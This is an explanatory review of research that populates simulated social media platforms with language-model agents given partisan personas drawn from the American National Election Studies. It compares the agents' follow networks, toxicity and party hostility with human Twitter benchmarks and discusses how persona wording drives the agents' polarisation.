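# Can language-model agents with partisan personas reproduce echo chambers and polarised political discourse?

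## Partisan agents, and how real partisans behave online

Social scientists have begun to fill simulated social networks with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Each copy of the model plays one user. A short text gives it a persona, such as a 32-year-old Democrat from California. The simulation then shows it some posts, and it can repost one, write its own, follow another user or do nothing. After thousands of such turns, a few hundred artificial users have formed a network by following one another, and researchers can check whether it has split along party lines and which users get the most attention.

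Researchers call these artificial users agents, and the text that describes one of them a persona. Much of the work models American politics, where the two-party system makes the sides easy to count. It looks mainly for homophily, the tendency to connect with others like oneself, and echo chambers, parts of a network where people mostly meet views they already share. Judging whether the agents reproduce these patterns accurately requires knowing how real partisans behave online, and the evidence on that is patchy.

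### From survey answers to an agent

Thomas Schelling simulated segregation person by person in the early 1970s, and social scientists have since built many agent-based models, in which each simulated individual follows a few simple rules. A modeller who wanted like-minded people to group together would set the strength of that tendency as a number. With a language model, the modeller can instead write that the agent is a strong Democrat, and the model fills in what such a person would probably do.

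Larooij and Törnberg (2025) list the usual parts of such an agent in their review of the field, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* Besides the persona, there is a list of allowed actions, often a memory that stores what has happened to the agent for later retrieval, and sometimes a planning module that has the agent make plans and act on them. In the simpler designs, the same model plays every Democrat and every Republican, and only the prompt (the text the model receives before it answers) differs.

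Many personas come from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a survey that asks American voters every four years about their backgrounds, party, vote and opinions. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) drew respondents at random from the 2020 wave and turned their answers into sentences addressed to the agent. Their sample persona is a married, white, non-religious woman of 32 with a graduate degree and a high income. She voted for Joe Biden, is a strong Democrat but only "slightly liberal", and worries most about health care, government and race relations. She loves scientists and journalists, hates Donald Trump and the National Rifle Association, and likes wine tasting.

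A fixed rule turns ANES respondents' ratings of parties, organisations and movements, on a scale from 0 to 100, into the agents' loves and hates. Items rated 90 or more go on the agent's love list, and items rated 10 or less go on its hate list. If a respondent gave the Republican Party a 10, the agent's persona therefore includes a sentence that it hates the party, but a rating of 11 adds no such sentence. This rule determines much of the agent's partisanship before it interacts with anyone.

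Each agent in this design has a private persona, which is included in every prompt it receives. From the persona, the model also writes a public biography of at most 140 characters, the only description of the agent that others see. On its turn, an agent sees ten posts and can repost one, share a news headline with its own comment, or do nothing. If it reposts, it sees the author's biography and follower count and decides whether to follow them. Agents cannot reply to or block each other, so they can express hostility only in their comments on the news and by declining to repost or follow others.

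### What the simulations are for

Researchers build simulated platforms mainly to test changes that people outside the company can rarely test on live users. A few researchers have altered real people's feeds, but most studies of social media rely on records of what happened, which cannot show how a discussion would have gone under a different ranking of posts. Platforms have also cut back researchers' access to their data. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, therefore built a minimal platform with 500 agents and changed one feature at a time. For example, they replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one, and in another run they hid the repost and follower counts. They aimed to reproduce the broad, well-documented patterns of online politics, not to match any real distribution exactly.

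This argument only works if the unaltered platform behaves like a real one for roughly the right reasons. Several mechanisms can produce the same pattern, so a simulated network that splits by party shows that the agents' behaviour is enough to cause a split, but not whether people split the same way. Larooij and Törnberg also warn in their review that a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about the world it is simulating, and may reproduce outcomes from that text.

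The other reason is to find out whether such agents could pass as a crowd of real partisans. Even simple software can make a single profile that passes when seen briefly. *Psychological Underpinnings of Partisan Bias in Tie Formation on Social Media* (Mosleh, Martel and Rand, 2024) reports an experiment on Twitter (now X) in early 2023 that used accounts with computer-generated faces. The accounts did little more than retweet news outlets that matched their supposed politics. In a pretest with 375 people, there was no evidence that participants took these accounts for bots more often than they did real Twitter profiles. The accounts ran on scripts, without a language model, and could not argue. A language model might add that ability.

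Both purposes require comparing agents with real people, and "polarised" is too vague a standard for that comparison. It can describe at least three things: who connects with whom, how strongly people prefer their own party, and how hostile they are to the other. Agents may match people on one of these but not the others.

### Who connects with whom

Follows are the easiest thing to count. The usual summary is the E-I index (for external and internal), which takes the number of ties between the two parties, *E*, and the number within them, *I*:

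E-I = (E − I) / (E + I)

The index runs from −1, where every tie stays inside a party, to +1, where every tie crosses party lines. Studies of real networks tend to report the share of ties that cross party lines, *s*. The index is that share minus the share that stays inside, *s* − (1 − *s*), or 2*s* − 1. If 21.5% of ties are cross-party, the index is 2 × 0.215 − 1 = −0.57.

The 21.5% figure comes from real data that Gopal, Kim and colleagues (2024) collected for *The national network of US state legislators on Twitter*, covering the accounts of 4,108 state legislators in the summer of 2020 and the 159,346 follows among them. The other standard benchmark is *Homophily, group size, and the diffusion of political information in social networks*, in which Halberstam and Knight (2016) mapped about 90 million follows among 2.2 million Twitter users who followed at least one candidate for the US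 House of Representatives in 2012. They counted a user as liberal or conservative according to which party's politicians the user followed more. Within this network, 33% of the accounts that liberals followed were conservative, and 20% of the accounts that conservatives followed were liberal.

These two percentages are shares of the accounts that users follow. Michailidis and colleagues, who use them to judge their agents, describe them as the share of liberal users who follow conservatives and of conservative users who follow liberals, which is a different quantity. A liberal who follows 60 people, one of them conservative, would count as following conservatives, though under 2% of the accounts they follow are conservative.

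Halberstam and Knight's averages also allow an estimate for the whole network. Liberals followed 58.6 others in it, 40.4 of them liberal; conservatives followed 68.5, of whom 57.8 were conservative. Weighting the groups by their size, 36% and 64%, gives about 20.6% cross-party follows overall. (Counted this way the separate shares come out a little lower than 33% and 20%, presumably because the published percentages average over users and these average over follows.)

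| Network | Cross-party share | E-I index |
|---|---|---|
| Follows among politically engaged users, 2012 (Halberstam and Knight) | 20.6% | -0.59 |
| Follows among state legislators, 2020 (Gopal and colleagues) | 21.5% | -0.57 |
| Mentions among state legislators, 2020 | 23.0% | -0.54 |
| Retweets among state legislators, 2020 | 9.5% | -0.81 |

The first two rows nearly agree partly by chance, since their populations have little in common. Legislators mostly follow colleagues from their own state (only 6.4% of their follows cross a state border), and they have to work with those colleagues whatever their party. With other traits held constant, sharing a party multiplied the odds of a follow by about four within a state and by about ten between states.

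Group size partly explains why liberals had more mixed feeds than conservatives in the 2012 network. Conservatives made up 64% of the users, so if people had followed others without regard to politics, liberals' lists would have been 64% conservative and conservatives' lists 36% liberal. The observed shares were 33% and 20%, each a little over half of the expected share. On these figures, liberals were hardly more open to the other side; there were just more conservatives to follow. The index also depends on group size. If people followed others without regard to politics, it would be 0 with two equal parties and about -0.08 with a 36–64 split.

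Neither network describes ordinary users, and both probably overstate how segregated ordinary users are. People who follow candidates for Congress care about politics more than most. In Halberstam and Knight's sample, segregation was 0.40 overall but 0.23 among users who followed politicians of both parties, on a scale where 0 means that the two camps have the same contacts. They suggest that their results may be an upper bound for Twitter at large. Users in the whole sample were also less segregated in the news outlets they followed (0.24) than in the people they followed.

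How far real platforms consist of echo chambers is disputed, as Larooij and Törnberg acknowledge in *Can We Fix Social Media?* before setting out to reproduce them. Echo chambers can look weaker still outside the United States. Rusche (2022), in *Few voices, strong echo*, examined all 1.78 million followers of German members of parliament and found low homogeneity overall. The exception was the right-wing populist AfD, whose politicians had very uniform followings, largely because of a small group of committed partisans. The best human figures for follows are around -0.6, and they come from people more political than the average user. Agents drawn from a general voter survey should, if anything, be less segregated than that, so a simulation that ends with an index near -1 has overshot.

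### Passing on and talking back

The last two rows of the table show that cross-party contact depends on the kind of connection. Legislators mentioned members of the other party about as readily as they followed them, but seldom retweeted them.

The same contrast appeared a decade earlier among the politically active public. In *Political Polarization on Twitter*, Conover, Ratkiewicz and colleagues (2011) gathered about 250,000 political tweets from the six weeks before the 2010 midterm elections and built two networks from them. One linked users to those they had retweeted, and the other linked users to those they had mentioned, including in replies. An algorithm then divided each network into two clusters using only the links, with no information about users' politics.

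The retweet network split into two clusters, one 93% right-leaning and the other 80% left-leaning, judging by a hand-checked sample of 1,000 users. Retweets between left- and right-leaning users occurred at 3% to 5% of the rate expected by chance. In the mention network, nearly everybody fell into a single cluster that was 40% left-leaning and 52% right-leaning, and links between the two sides occurred at 68% to 77% of the chance rate. People still favoured their own side when mentioning others, but far less than when retweeting.

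Conover and colleagues describe much of the content of cross-party mentions as disparaging, and suspect that some users deliberately provoked opponents by adding the other side's hashtags to their own messages. Because they selected tweets by political hashtag, their sample includes few casual users. Their findings are still a demanding test for agents, which must reproduce two opposite patterns in the same users. These users retweet almost only their own side, but they also mention opponents fairly often, and much of that contact is unfriendly. On a platform without replies, agents can reproduce only the first pattern.

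People also seem to share things with an audience in mind. In *Motivations to connect with like-minded audiences increase partisan sharing on social media*, Marie and Petersen (2025) combined a field study of news sharing on Twitter with two online experiments. They concluded that partisans share political news they agree with partly because they expect like-minded followers to approve, and hold back when it might upset followers who disagree. An agent may repost the same articles because its persona states that it loves Joe Biden, but its behaviour would then differ from a real partisan's as soon as its audience changed.

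### Preference for one's own party

A network can split by party even if nobody prefers their own party, because people follow neighbours, colleagues and fans of the same things, who tend to share their politics, and the platform also recommends accounts. To isolate the effect of party, Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2021), in *Shared partisanship dramatically increases social tie formation in a Twitter field experiment*, created accounts that were identical except for the party they supported and how strongly they expressed that support. The researchers randomly assigned 842 users, all of whom had retweeted Fox News or MSNBC, to be followed by one of these accounts, and counted who followed back.

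Users were nearly three times as likely to follow back an account of their own party as one of the other party, a gap of 9.3 percentage points (95% interval 5 to 13.5). These figures imply follow-back rates of roughly 14% and 5%. The preference was equally strong among Democrats and Republicans, and did not clearly depend on whether the account was a mild or a strong partisan. The sample is smaller than planned because Twitter stopped the accounts from following more people after two days, but the effect is large relative to its uncertainty.

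This is a better target for agents than any E-I index, since it isolates a single decision by a single user. Most people did nothing when a stranger from their own party followed them, so an agent that always follows its own side and never the other would get the direction of the partisan bias right but greatly overstate its size.

People may favour accounts from their own party because they like that party or because they dislike the other one, and comparing only those two kinds of account cannot separate the motives. The 2023 experiment by Mosleh, Martel and Rand, which reached 3,013 users, also included a politically neutral account. Users followed back a same-party account 8.1 percentage points more often than the neutral one, and an opposing account 9.9 points less often. The difference between the two effects was not significant, so attraction and aversion contributed about equally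 among these users. When the accounts openly identified themselves as bots, the gap between same-party and opposing accounts shrank from 17.9 points to 4.7, although a pretest had found no difference in how useful people expected bot and human accounts to be. Most of the partisan preference therefore seems to have concerned the person behind the account rather than the posts.

The balance shifted in a follow-up survey in which 990 Twitter users only said what they would do. Aversion was clearly the stronger effect. Responses were 20.5 points lower for the opposing account and 6.2 points higher for the friendly one, though the second difference was statistically uncertain. Among respondents who said they had retweeted Fox News or MSNBC, the two effects no longer differed significantly. The mixture an agent should show therefore depends on whether it represents the politically active minority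 or account holders in general.

### Hostility to the other party

Blocking someone is a stronger act than declining to follow them, and it follows a different pattern. *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter* (Martel, Mosleh and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which partisan accounts followed Twitter users and the researchers recorded who blocked them. In the first, users were about 12 times as likely to block an account of the other party as one of their own. In the second, they blocked opponents about four times as often as a neutral account, and blocked their own side no less often than the neutral one. Blocking therefore reflects almost entirely aversion to the other party, not favouritism toward one's own.

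Blocking was also more partisan among Democrats than Republicans, unlike following back. In the first experiment, Democrats were about 26 times as likely to block an opponent as an ally, and Republicans about three times. Martel and colleagues attribute this mainly to what the accounts posted, since the Republican accounts retweeted right-leaning outlets that Democrats may have found slanted or of low quality. In a survey version, where the accounts had posted nothing, they found no significant difference between the parties.

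Surveys measure hostility with the feeling thermometer, a question that asks people to rate a party or a person from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Subtracting a person's rating of the other party from the rating of their own gives a standard score for affective polarisation, the combination of warmth towards one's own side and dislike of the other. A person who gives 70 and 25 scores 45, but so does a person who gives 95 and 50 and isn't hostile to either party. The rating of the other party is therefore the better measure of hostility. Levine's *affective polarization is symmetrical* charts the ANES series, in which Democrats and Republicans both rated the other party at almost 50 in the late 1970s. Those ratings have since dropped to the mid-twenties, and about one partisan in four now gives the other party a zero. Good Authority's *Americans’ views of the opposite party have declined even further*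 (2025) reports a further fall in the 2024 wave.

The toxicity score is a separate measure of what people write. A classifier gives each message a number from 0 to 1, the estimated probability that it is rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone out of a discussion. The most common classifier is Google's Perspective API. It scores tone without identifying the target, so it can miss a polite post full of contempt for Republicans and flag a profane one about football.

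Toxicity among real users is uneven, so agents could match a platform's average toxicity and still put the abuse in the wrong places. In *The social media discourse of engaged partisans is toxic*, researchers scored a sample of more than 260 million comments from 9,364 communities on the discussion site Reddit. Toxicity had little to do with how one-sided a community was when its members were only modestly partisan, but it rose steeply with one-sidedness in highly segregated communities. This steep rise appeared on both the left and the right, whether or not the community was about politics. According to *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media*, among tweets in which members of the US Congress referred to a party, the more toxic ones drew more retweets. The most retweeted were highly toxic tweets by Democrats about Republicans.

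## Survey-based partisans on a minimal platform

Larooij and Törnberg's 2025 platform grew out of an earlier simulation in which agents could talk to one another but not choose whom to follow. In *Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models* (2023), Törnberg, Valeeva and colleagues modelled 500 agents on ANES respondents who said they used Twitter, and used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to simulate their activity over roughly one day in July 2020. Some agents shared one of that day's news stories with a comment, and others then liked or replied to the posts.

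The researchers generated the follow network beforehand. Every agent followed 30 others, and the probability of a tie between agents *i* and *j* was proportional to

1 − |P*i* − P*j*|^H

P is an agent's partisan score, calculated as the respondent's rating of the Republican Party minus their rating of the Democratic Party, divided by 100, so it runs from −1 to +1. H sets the strength of homophily. Agents with identical scores are the most likely to be connected. If two scores differ by more than 1, the formula gives a negative number, which presumably means no tie, so a committed Democrat and a committed Republican could never follow each other. The model assumed an echo chamber, and the experiment tested how agents would behave inside it under three ways of ranking the feed.

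| Feed in Törnberg and colleagues | Toxicity score | Cross-party comments (E-I) | Cross-party likes (E-I) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular posts from followed accounts | 0.09 | 5.5% (-0.89) | 1.5% (-0.97) |
| Most popular posts from everyone | 0.13 | 15% (-0.70) | 11% (-0.78) |
| Posts with most likes from the other party | 0.07 | 66.5% (0.33) | 41% (-0.18) |

The result in the top row mostly reflects an assumption built into the simulation. The middle row is more informative because the follow network played no part. Agents saw popular posts from everybody and still gave 89% of their likes to their own side. The ranking rule explains much of the result in the bottom row. It promoted posts that opponents had already liked, such as one about LGBTQ representation in country music, so some rise in cross-party contact was inevitable.

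The toxicity of 0.13 in the middle row is about the average for English-language tweets from the United States. The agents reached it with a reply prompt that asked each of them to pick a post its persona would react to emotionally, and expressly allowed it to swear, threaten, lie and make personal attacks. Language models are normally more polite than Twitter users, as Törnberg and colleagues note, and this prompt pushed them the other way. We can therefore learn little from the match about how hostile the agents would have been without those instructions.

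### One agent's turn

In Larooij and Törnberg's 2025 platform, the agents build the follow network themselves. The researchers again used 500 personas from the 2020 ANES, and limited the agents to posting, reposting and following. A run lasts 10,000 steps, or about 20 turns per agent, and takes several hours. They ran each version of the platform five times.

When it is the turn of the 32-year-old strong Democrat described earlier, the program sends the model her persona, some news headlines and ten posts, five from accounts she follows and five popular ones from accounts she doesn't.

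When the model, playing one agent, reposts another agent's complaint about the cost of health care, the post's repost count goes up by one. This improves its chances of appearing among the popular posts in other feeds, and the reposting agent's followers may now see it too. The program then shows the model the short biography and follower count of the post's author and asks whether the agent wants to follow this person. If the answer is yes, the author's posts will compete for the five places in her feed for posts from accounts she follows. If she comments on a headline instead, her comment joins the pool of posts that others might see.

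An agent can therefore follow someone only after reposting them. People on real platforms commonly follow opponents to keep an eye on them and colleagues whose politics they ignore, but the agents can't do either.

### What the five runs produced

The networks split sharply by party in all five runs, with an E-I index ranging from −0.74 to −0.89 and averaging −0.84.

Converting that into a share of cross-party ties depends on how independents are counted. Michailidis and colleagues, who work with the same platform code, leave out ties between partisans and independents. Counted this way, a mean of −0.84 means that 8% of ties cross party lines, with the five runs ranging from 5.5% to 13%. If independents counted as a third group, the 8% would also include ties between partisans and independents, and Democrats and Republicans would be further apart than the figure suggests. Either way, the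 agents' networks are more divided by party than the human networks, where about 21% of follows cross party lines.

Attention was also very unequal. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything, was 0.83 for followers and 0.94 for reposts. It would be 0.83 if 17% of agents shared all the followers equally and the rest had none, and 0.94 if 6% of posts shared all the reposts equally. The real distributions are smoother, but these examples illustrate roughly how little attention most agents and posts received.

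The weakest of the three results concerns extreme voices. Larooij and Törnberg correlated each agent's partisan strength (the absolute value of P) with the followers and reposts it received. The correlations were positive, which fits the idea of a "social media prism" in which the most partisan users get more attention than their numbers warrant. But the correlations were only about 0.1, so partisan strength accounts for about 1% of the variation in attention.

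This measure is also somewhat circular. The party ratings that define P also determine whether a persona includes a sentence about loving or hating a party, so agents with high scores tend to have more emphatic prompts and presumably write more emphatic posts.

### Six changes to the platform

Larooij and Törnberg then changed the platform in six ways, all more drastic than any company would be likely to accept. The results should therefore be close to the most that each idea could achieve, at least with these agents.

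Two of the changes only removed information. Without follower and repost counts, agents reposted and followed slightly more, and little else changed. In the reasons the model generated for its choices, agents often treated a high follower count as a sign of influence. Without biographies, the networks were about as divided as before, which makes sense because an agent sees a biography only after choosing to repost a post. Most of the party sorting has probably happened by then.

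A third change increased the share of posts from the other party in the feed. Agents kept reposting their own side, and no measure changed much. Prioritising posts with few reposts reduced inequality somewhat but did not affect party sorting.

The chronological feed, which shows the most recent posts regardless of popularity, reduced inequality the most. The Gini coefficient fell from 0.83 to 0.51 for followers and from 0.94 to 0.73 for reposts, because popular posts no longer gained extra visibility. Party sorting didn't improve, and the correlation between partisan strength and attention rose. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts stand out more against a neutral background.

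The paper's figures can't rule out a more mundane explanation. When popularity leads to more popularity, much of an agent's success comes from luck, such as an early repost that happens to lead to many more. Luck adds variation unrelated to partisanship, which lowers the correlation. Without this feedback, the correlation can rise even if agents like extreme posts exactly as much as before. Separating the two explanations would require knowing how many more reposts a strong partisan receives than a mild one under each feed, since a correlation depends on both that difference and the noise around it.

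The sixth change, called bridging attributes, scored posts for constructive qualities and showed agents the highest-scoring ones. It was the only change that substantially weakened the link between partisan strength and attention, and none reduced party sorting more. Even so, the index moved only from −0.84 to −0.74, which means cross-party ties rose from 8% to 13% of all ties. One of the five runs of the unaltered platform also reached −0.74. The improvement may well be real, since it compares averages, but it is no larger than the differences between runs. The change also concentrated even more attention on a small set of high-scoring posts.

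The effect is modest because a ranking rule can change which posts an agent sees but not its persona, including any sentence about hating the other party. An agent whose persona says it hates Republicans will still treat a courteous Republican post as Republican, and it needs only one post out of ten that it prefers.

Field evidence from real users partly agrees with this ordering. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) re-ranked the feeds of 9,386 people for six months around the 2024 US election and reduced their affective polarisation. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the organisers' account, contrasts this with the 2020 studies of Meta's platforms, which found no such effect, and attributes the difference to what each project tested. The Meta studies tried chronological feeds, fewer reshares and more content from the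 other side, whereas the challenge looked for content that bridges the divide. The simulated agents also responded to constructive posts and ignored a mere increase in opponents' posts. But the field experiment measured how people felt about the parties, while the simulation measured whom agents followed, so the two agree only on which kind of change works.

### Is the platform the cause?

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the problems may lie in "the very architecture of social media platforms" rather than in the details of ranking. In their explanation, reposting both spreads a post and determines whose biography an agent sees. Agents repost what they react to, which is mostly partisan, and this builds a partisan network that supplies more partisan posts. Richter (2025) reported in a Science news item, *Don't blame the algorithms for online polarization*, that echo chambers and extreme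 voices "always emerged" in the tests.

The paper's own results suggest that ranking causes much of the inequality. Half of the standard feed consists of popular posts from strangers, which is a simple form of ranking by engagement, although Larooij and Törnberg describe the platform as free of engagement optimisation. Replacing that feed with a chronological one removed a large part of the inequality, but some remained, so ranking is not the only cause.

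The case is better for party sorting, which survived all six changes. But those changes all concerned what agents saw. Every version kept the same personas and the rule that an agent must repost someone before following them. Either could have caused the sorting, and the experiment can't distinguish between them because it varied neither. In their checklist for such studies, Michailidis and colleagues write that a claim about architecture requires varying the architecture while holding the personas fixed. Larooij and Törnberg did that for feeds and displays, but not for the reposting rule, which their explanation depends on.

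Agents on this platform decide twice, once to repost and once to follow, which could greatly increase partisan sorting. Suppose an agent sees equal numbers of posts from both parties and prefers its own side by 3 to 1, about the ratio at which real Twitter users followed back strangers in Mosleh and colleagues' field experiment. If it decided only whether to follow, a quarter of its ties would cross party lines, for an index of −0.5. Applying the same preference at both stages gives a ratio of 9 to 1, so 10% of ties cross party lines and the index is −0.8. That is close to the observed −0.84, without an extreme preference at either stage.

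This is the most favourable reading of the architecture claim, but it also suggests that the platform is unrealistic. The Twitter users Conover and colleagues studied retweeted almost only their own side, so real people who could only follow those they had retweeted would probably end up even more segregated than the agents. Real networks are more mixed than that, presumably because people find accounts to follow in many other ways. No run of the simulation gave agents another way to find accounts.

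Törnberg's own paper from the same month, *Online Homogeneity Can Emerge Without Filtering Algorithms or Homophily Preferences* (2025), makes the architecture claim harder to sustain. It adapts Schelling's segregation model to online groups without a language model. The model has 100 agents, each with one of two fixed opinions, spread across 20 groups. At each step an agent meets ten random members of its group and moves to another group if too few of them share its opinion. If agents leave only when none of the ten agrees with them, the chance of leaving an evenly mixed group is 1 in 1,024, and the groups stay mixed. If they also leave when just one agrees, the chance is 11 in 1,024, and the groups sort themselves almost completely. Each departure leaves the remaining minority with fewer like-minded members, so more of them leave.

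Törnberg argues that follow networks on platforms such as X are unlikely to behave like this, because unfollowing someone changes one's own feed but doesn't make anyone else want to leave. He concludes that such networks are "unlikely to produce more homogeneity than users desire". If that held for the simulated platform, an index of −0.84 would mostly measure what the agents wanted from the start. The reposting loop may be an exception, since it works through what agents see and not through departures, in which case its contribution needs measuring.

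### What a minimal model has to show

Larooij and Törnberg have a reasonable defence against complaints that their platform is unlike X. They set out to reproduce only broad patterns, and a model with few parts is easier to understand. Törnberg and colleagues had already argued in 2023 that each added parameter makes the results harder to interpret. On this view, missing features and inexact numbers are acceptable, including an index of −0.84 where people have about −0.6. In their 2025 paper, Larooij and Törnberg also present their findings as a starting point for further research, and admit that language-model agents are black boxes that may carry social biases.

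The defence works for some purposes. If a network splits by party without a partisan ranking algorithm, such an algorithm isn't necessary for a split, at least among these agents. The defence works less well for the claim about causes. Larooij and Törnberg's own review of the field holds simulations to a stricter standard, operational validity, which requires a model to be accurate in the respects that matter for its purpose. For simulated social media, they write, this means checking how and when users react to one another and how those reactions interact with the platform's algorithms. The journal version of the review is titled *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (2025). Matching three familiar patterns at the end of a run does not test whether any individual repost or follow is one a person would have made.

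In Schelling's model, agents content with only 30% of neighbours like themselves still ended up almost completely segregated. The result was surprising because their preferences were so mild, and readers could attribute the gap between those preferences and the outcome to interaction. Larooij and Törnberg report the outcome of their simulation but not how partisan their agents were before they interacted, so the size of the gap is unknown.

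The platform's own contribution may be small, since the model receives the agent's party, vote, loves and hates again with every decision. A person given those instructions and asked some 20 times which of ten posts to share could end up among like-minded users whatever the platform's design. When Michailidis and colleagues removed the partisan sentences and left the platform unchanged, cross-party ties rose towards human levels.

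## The same platform with partisan statements removed

Larooij and Törnberg changed the platform while using the same personas. A year later, Michailidis and colleagues, including Törnberg, kept the platform the same and changed only what the personas included about party politics. They also questioned the agents before the agents had seen any posts. This measured how partisan the agents were at the start, which the earlier study had not done.

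Each run had 500 agents and 5,000 steps, or about ten turns per agent, and the researchers ran every setting ten times. The main results come from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, with a feed that Larooij and Törnberg had also tried. It shows five posts from accounts the agent follows and five picked by an algorithm that favours the opposing party. The researchers repeated the runs with a chronological feed and with three more models (GPT-5.4 mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Mistral Small 3.2) and got consistent results. None of the four models is a flagship. GPT-5.4 mini cost so much that the researchers cut its runs to 200 agents and 2,000 steps.

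### Three layers of partisanship

The sample persona, the 32-year-old Californian who voted for Biden, has party politics in three places.

| Layer | Content in the sample persona |
|---|---|
| Love and hate lists | Loves Democrats, Joe Biden, scientists and journalists; hates Donald Trump, the National Rifle Association and Christian fundamentalists |
| Party | Strong Democrat |
| Past vote | Voted for Biden in 2020 |
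| Never removed | Slightly liberal; worries about health care, government and race relations; age, sex, race, religion, income, education, state; works as a data analyst; likes wine tasting, art galleries and podcasts |

Michailidis and colleagues removed the layers cumulatively. The first reduced version lacks the lists, the second the lists and the party, and the third all three. Even the third version contains clues to party. A language model can guess as easily as a reader that a white, non-religious Californian with a graduate degree who is slightly liberal and worries about race relations is probably a Democrat. The researchers kept these details because agents with no politics at all would trivially stop sorting by party.

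The researchers made each cut in two ways. They first removed the partisan statements from only the public biography, so an agent looked less partisan to others but kept its full private persona. They then removed the statements from both the biography and the persona.

### What the agents answered before they met

The questionnaire has three parts. Agents rate the parties and the candidates on the feeling thermometer. They judge whether members of each party are intelligent, honest, generous, hypocritical, selfish or mean, with "don't know" as an option. They also say whether they would follow a member of each party, or someone who loves or hates a party's leader. The researchers asked the model each question separately, with the whole persona in the prompt and no record of earlier answers.

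With full personas, the gap between agents' ratings of their own party and the other one was about 15 points wider than among the ANES respondents whose answers had gone into the personas. Without the love and hate lists, the gap matched the survey. Without the lists, the party or the vote, it was smaller than in the survey but still above zero.

It is odd that the lists cause errors, since they come from the respondents' own thermometer ratings and so give the agents a rough copy of the answer. The errors probably arise because the lists keep only the most extreme ratings. Suppose a respondent gave Biden 95, the Democratic Party 75 and the Republican Party 25. Her persona would include that she loves Biden but leave out the two milder ratings. The model would have to guess those, and it presumably guesses too high for the Democratic Party and too low for the Republican Party.

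The judgements of character were more extreme. Agents with full personas almost uniformly credited their own party with the good traits and the other with the bad ones. Every Democratic agent described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and Republican agents described Democrats the same way. The ANES has no comparable questions, but only about one American partisan in four rates the other party at zero on the thermometer, so real partisans are unlikely to be unanimous about its members' characters.

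Removing the love and hate lists left these judgements unchanged, and agents were just as unwilling to follow opponents as before. Both softened only when the party sentence was removed too. Michailidis and colleagues conclude that each layer affects the answers that correspond to it, so sentences made from thermometer ratings change the ratings, and a sentence about party membership changes how agents judge members. A ceiling effect is another possible explanation. If being a strong Democrat is enough to make an agent refuse every Republican, a list of hatreds can't make it refuse more, and deleting the list will appear to do nothing. The cumulative order always removes the lists before the party sentence, so that order alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

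After the researchers removed all three layers, 46.0% of Democratic agents and 22.4% of Republican agents said they would follow a member of the other party. Michailidis and colleagues compare these figures with the 33% and 20% that Halberstam and Knight found on Twitter. The Twitter figures are percentages of accounts followed, not of people willing to follow, so the Republican figures are less comparable than they look.

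The difference between the parties is also suspect. On Twitter it largely reflected group size, which can't affect a questionnaire that each agent answers alone. The field experiments on Twitter did not find Republicans more partisan than Democrats either. The model seems to portray Republicans as more closed to the other side by default, and this becomes visible when the persona contains fewer explicit instructions.

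### What happened to the network

With full personas, almost no ties crossed party lines, even though half of the feed prioritised the other party's posts. Removing partisan statements from the public biographies barely changed this, just as removing biographies altogether had barely changed Larooij and Törnberg's networks. The agents still used their full private personas to write and choose posts.

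Removing both the love and hate lists and the party sentence from the private personas produced a large, statistically significant shift. Removing the lists alone did not make a large difference. The table shows the questionnaire and network results side by side for each version.

| Private persona | Thermometer gap | Traits and stated follows | Cross-party ties on the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
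| Full | About 15 points wider than the ANES | Almost wholly one-sided | Almost none |
| Without lists | Matches the ANES | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Without lists and party | Narrower than the ANES | Less one-sided | Large rise; Republican agents near the Twitter benchmark |
| Without lists, party and vote | Narrower still | Less one-sided again, Republicans more reluctant than Democrats | Democratic agents near the benchmark too |

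The benchmark in the last column is 21.5%, the share of follows that cross party lines among the state legislators studied by Gopal and colleagues. No row matches every human figure. The version that matches the human thermometer gap still produces a segregated network. Once Democratic agents follow enough Republicans, their liking for their own party and their dislike of the other are both weaker than in the human data.

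Michailidis and colleagues describe the change as a move from complete segregation toward almost full integration, which overstates it if the ties end up near 21.5%. Removing the partisan statements from the personas only brings the agents closer to politically engaged Twitter users, who are quite segregated.

Removing the partisan statements also weakened the link between an agent's partisan strength and the number of reposts it received. An agent's strength score comes from the survey, so removing the statements does not change it. The weaker link therefore suggests that emphatic prompts caused some of the extra attention extreme voices received in these simulations. Agents' tendency to form tight clusters, whatever their party, did not change significantly.

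### Is the split an artefact?

Michailidis and colleagues call the segregated network a collective artefact, meaning that it arises from how researchers specified the personas instead of from the agents' interaction. The term persona artefact makes that source explicit. The criticism is serious because researchers run simulations to learn from the interaction.

A network's sensitivity to its personas doesn't show that its partisan split is an artefact. Twitter's follow network would also become more mixed if people with no party replaced its strong partisans, but that wouldn't make the original split an artefact. The personas must also be more partisan than the people they are based on. The thermometer gap is evidence of this for feelings. For follows, the best human comparison is the follow-back experiment on Twitter, where the party gap was about 9 percentage points, whereas the agents'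 stated preference for their own side was at its maximum.

This also shows that, at least in Michailidis and colleagues' version of the platform, the severe split did not grow out of mild preferences as it does in Schelling's model. Agents with full personas already refused opponents when asked before the first post. Interaction could hardly have made the network more segregated than those answers implied, so neither reposting nor a feedback loop is needed to explain the near-total split. With the reduced personas, interaction could have increased segregation. Measuring by how much would require a comparison with agents who choose whom to follow from a fixed set of posts, so that no agent's choice affects what the others see.

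### Why a survey answer weighs so much

Michailidis and colleagues suggest that salience may explain this. ANES interviewers ask everybody about every topic, including ones the respondent never thinks about. Somebody who dislikes the National Rifle Association when asked, but otherwise never thinks about it, becomes an agent with a sentence about hating it in every prompt. A person's opinions come to mind when something calls them up, but the agent's are always in the model's input, and the model tends to produce text that fits them.

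The explanation is plausible but somewhat understates the survey, which does record intensity. The sample persona is a *strong* Democrat, and her profile includes feelings at the ends of the scale and the problems she considers most important. However, the survey can't show how often any of this would affect what she reposts.

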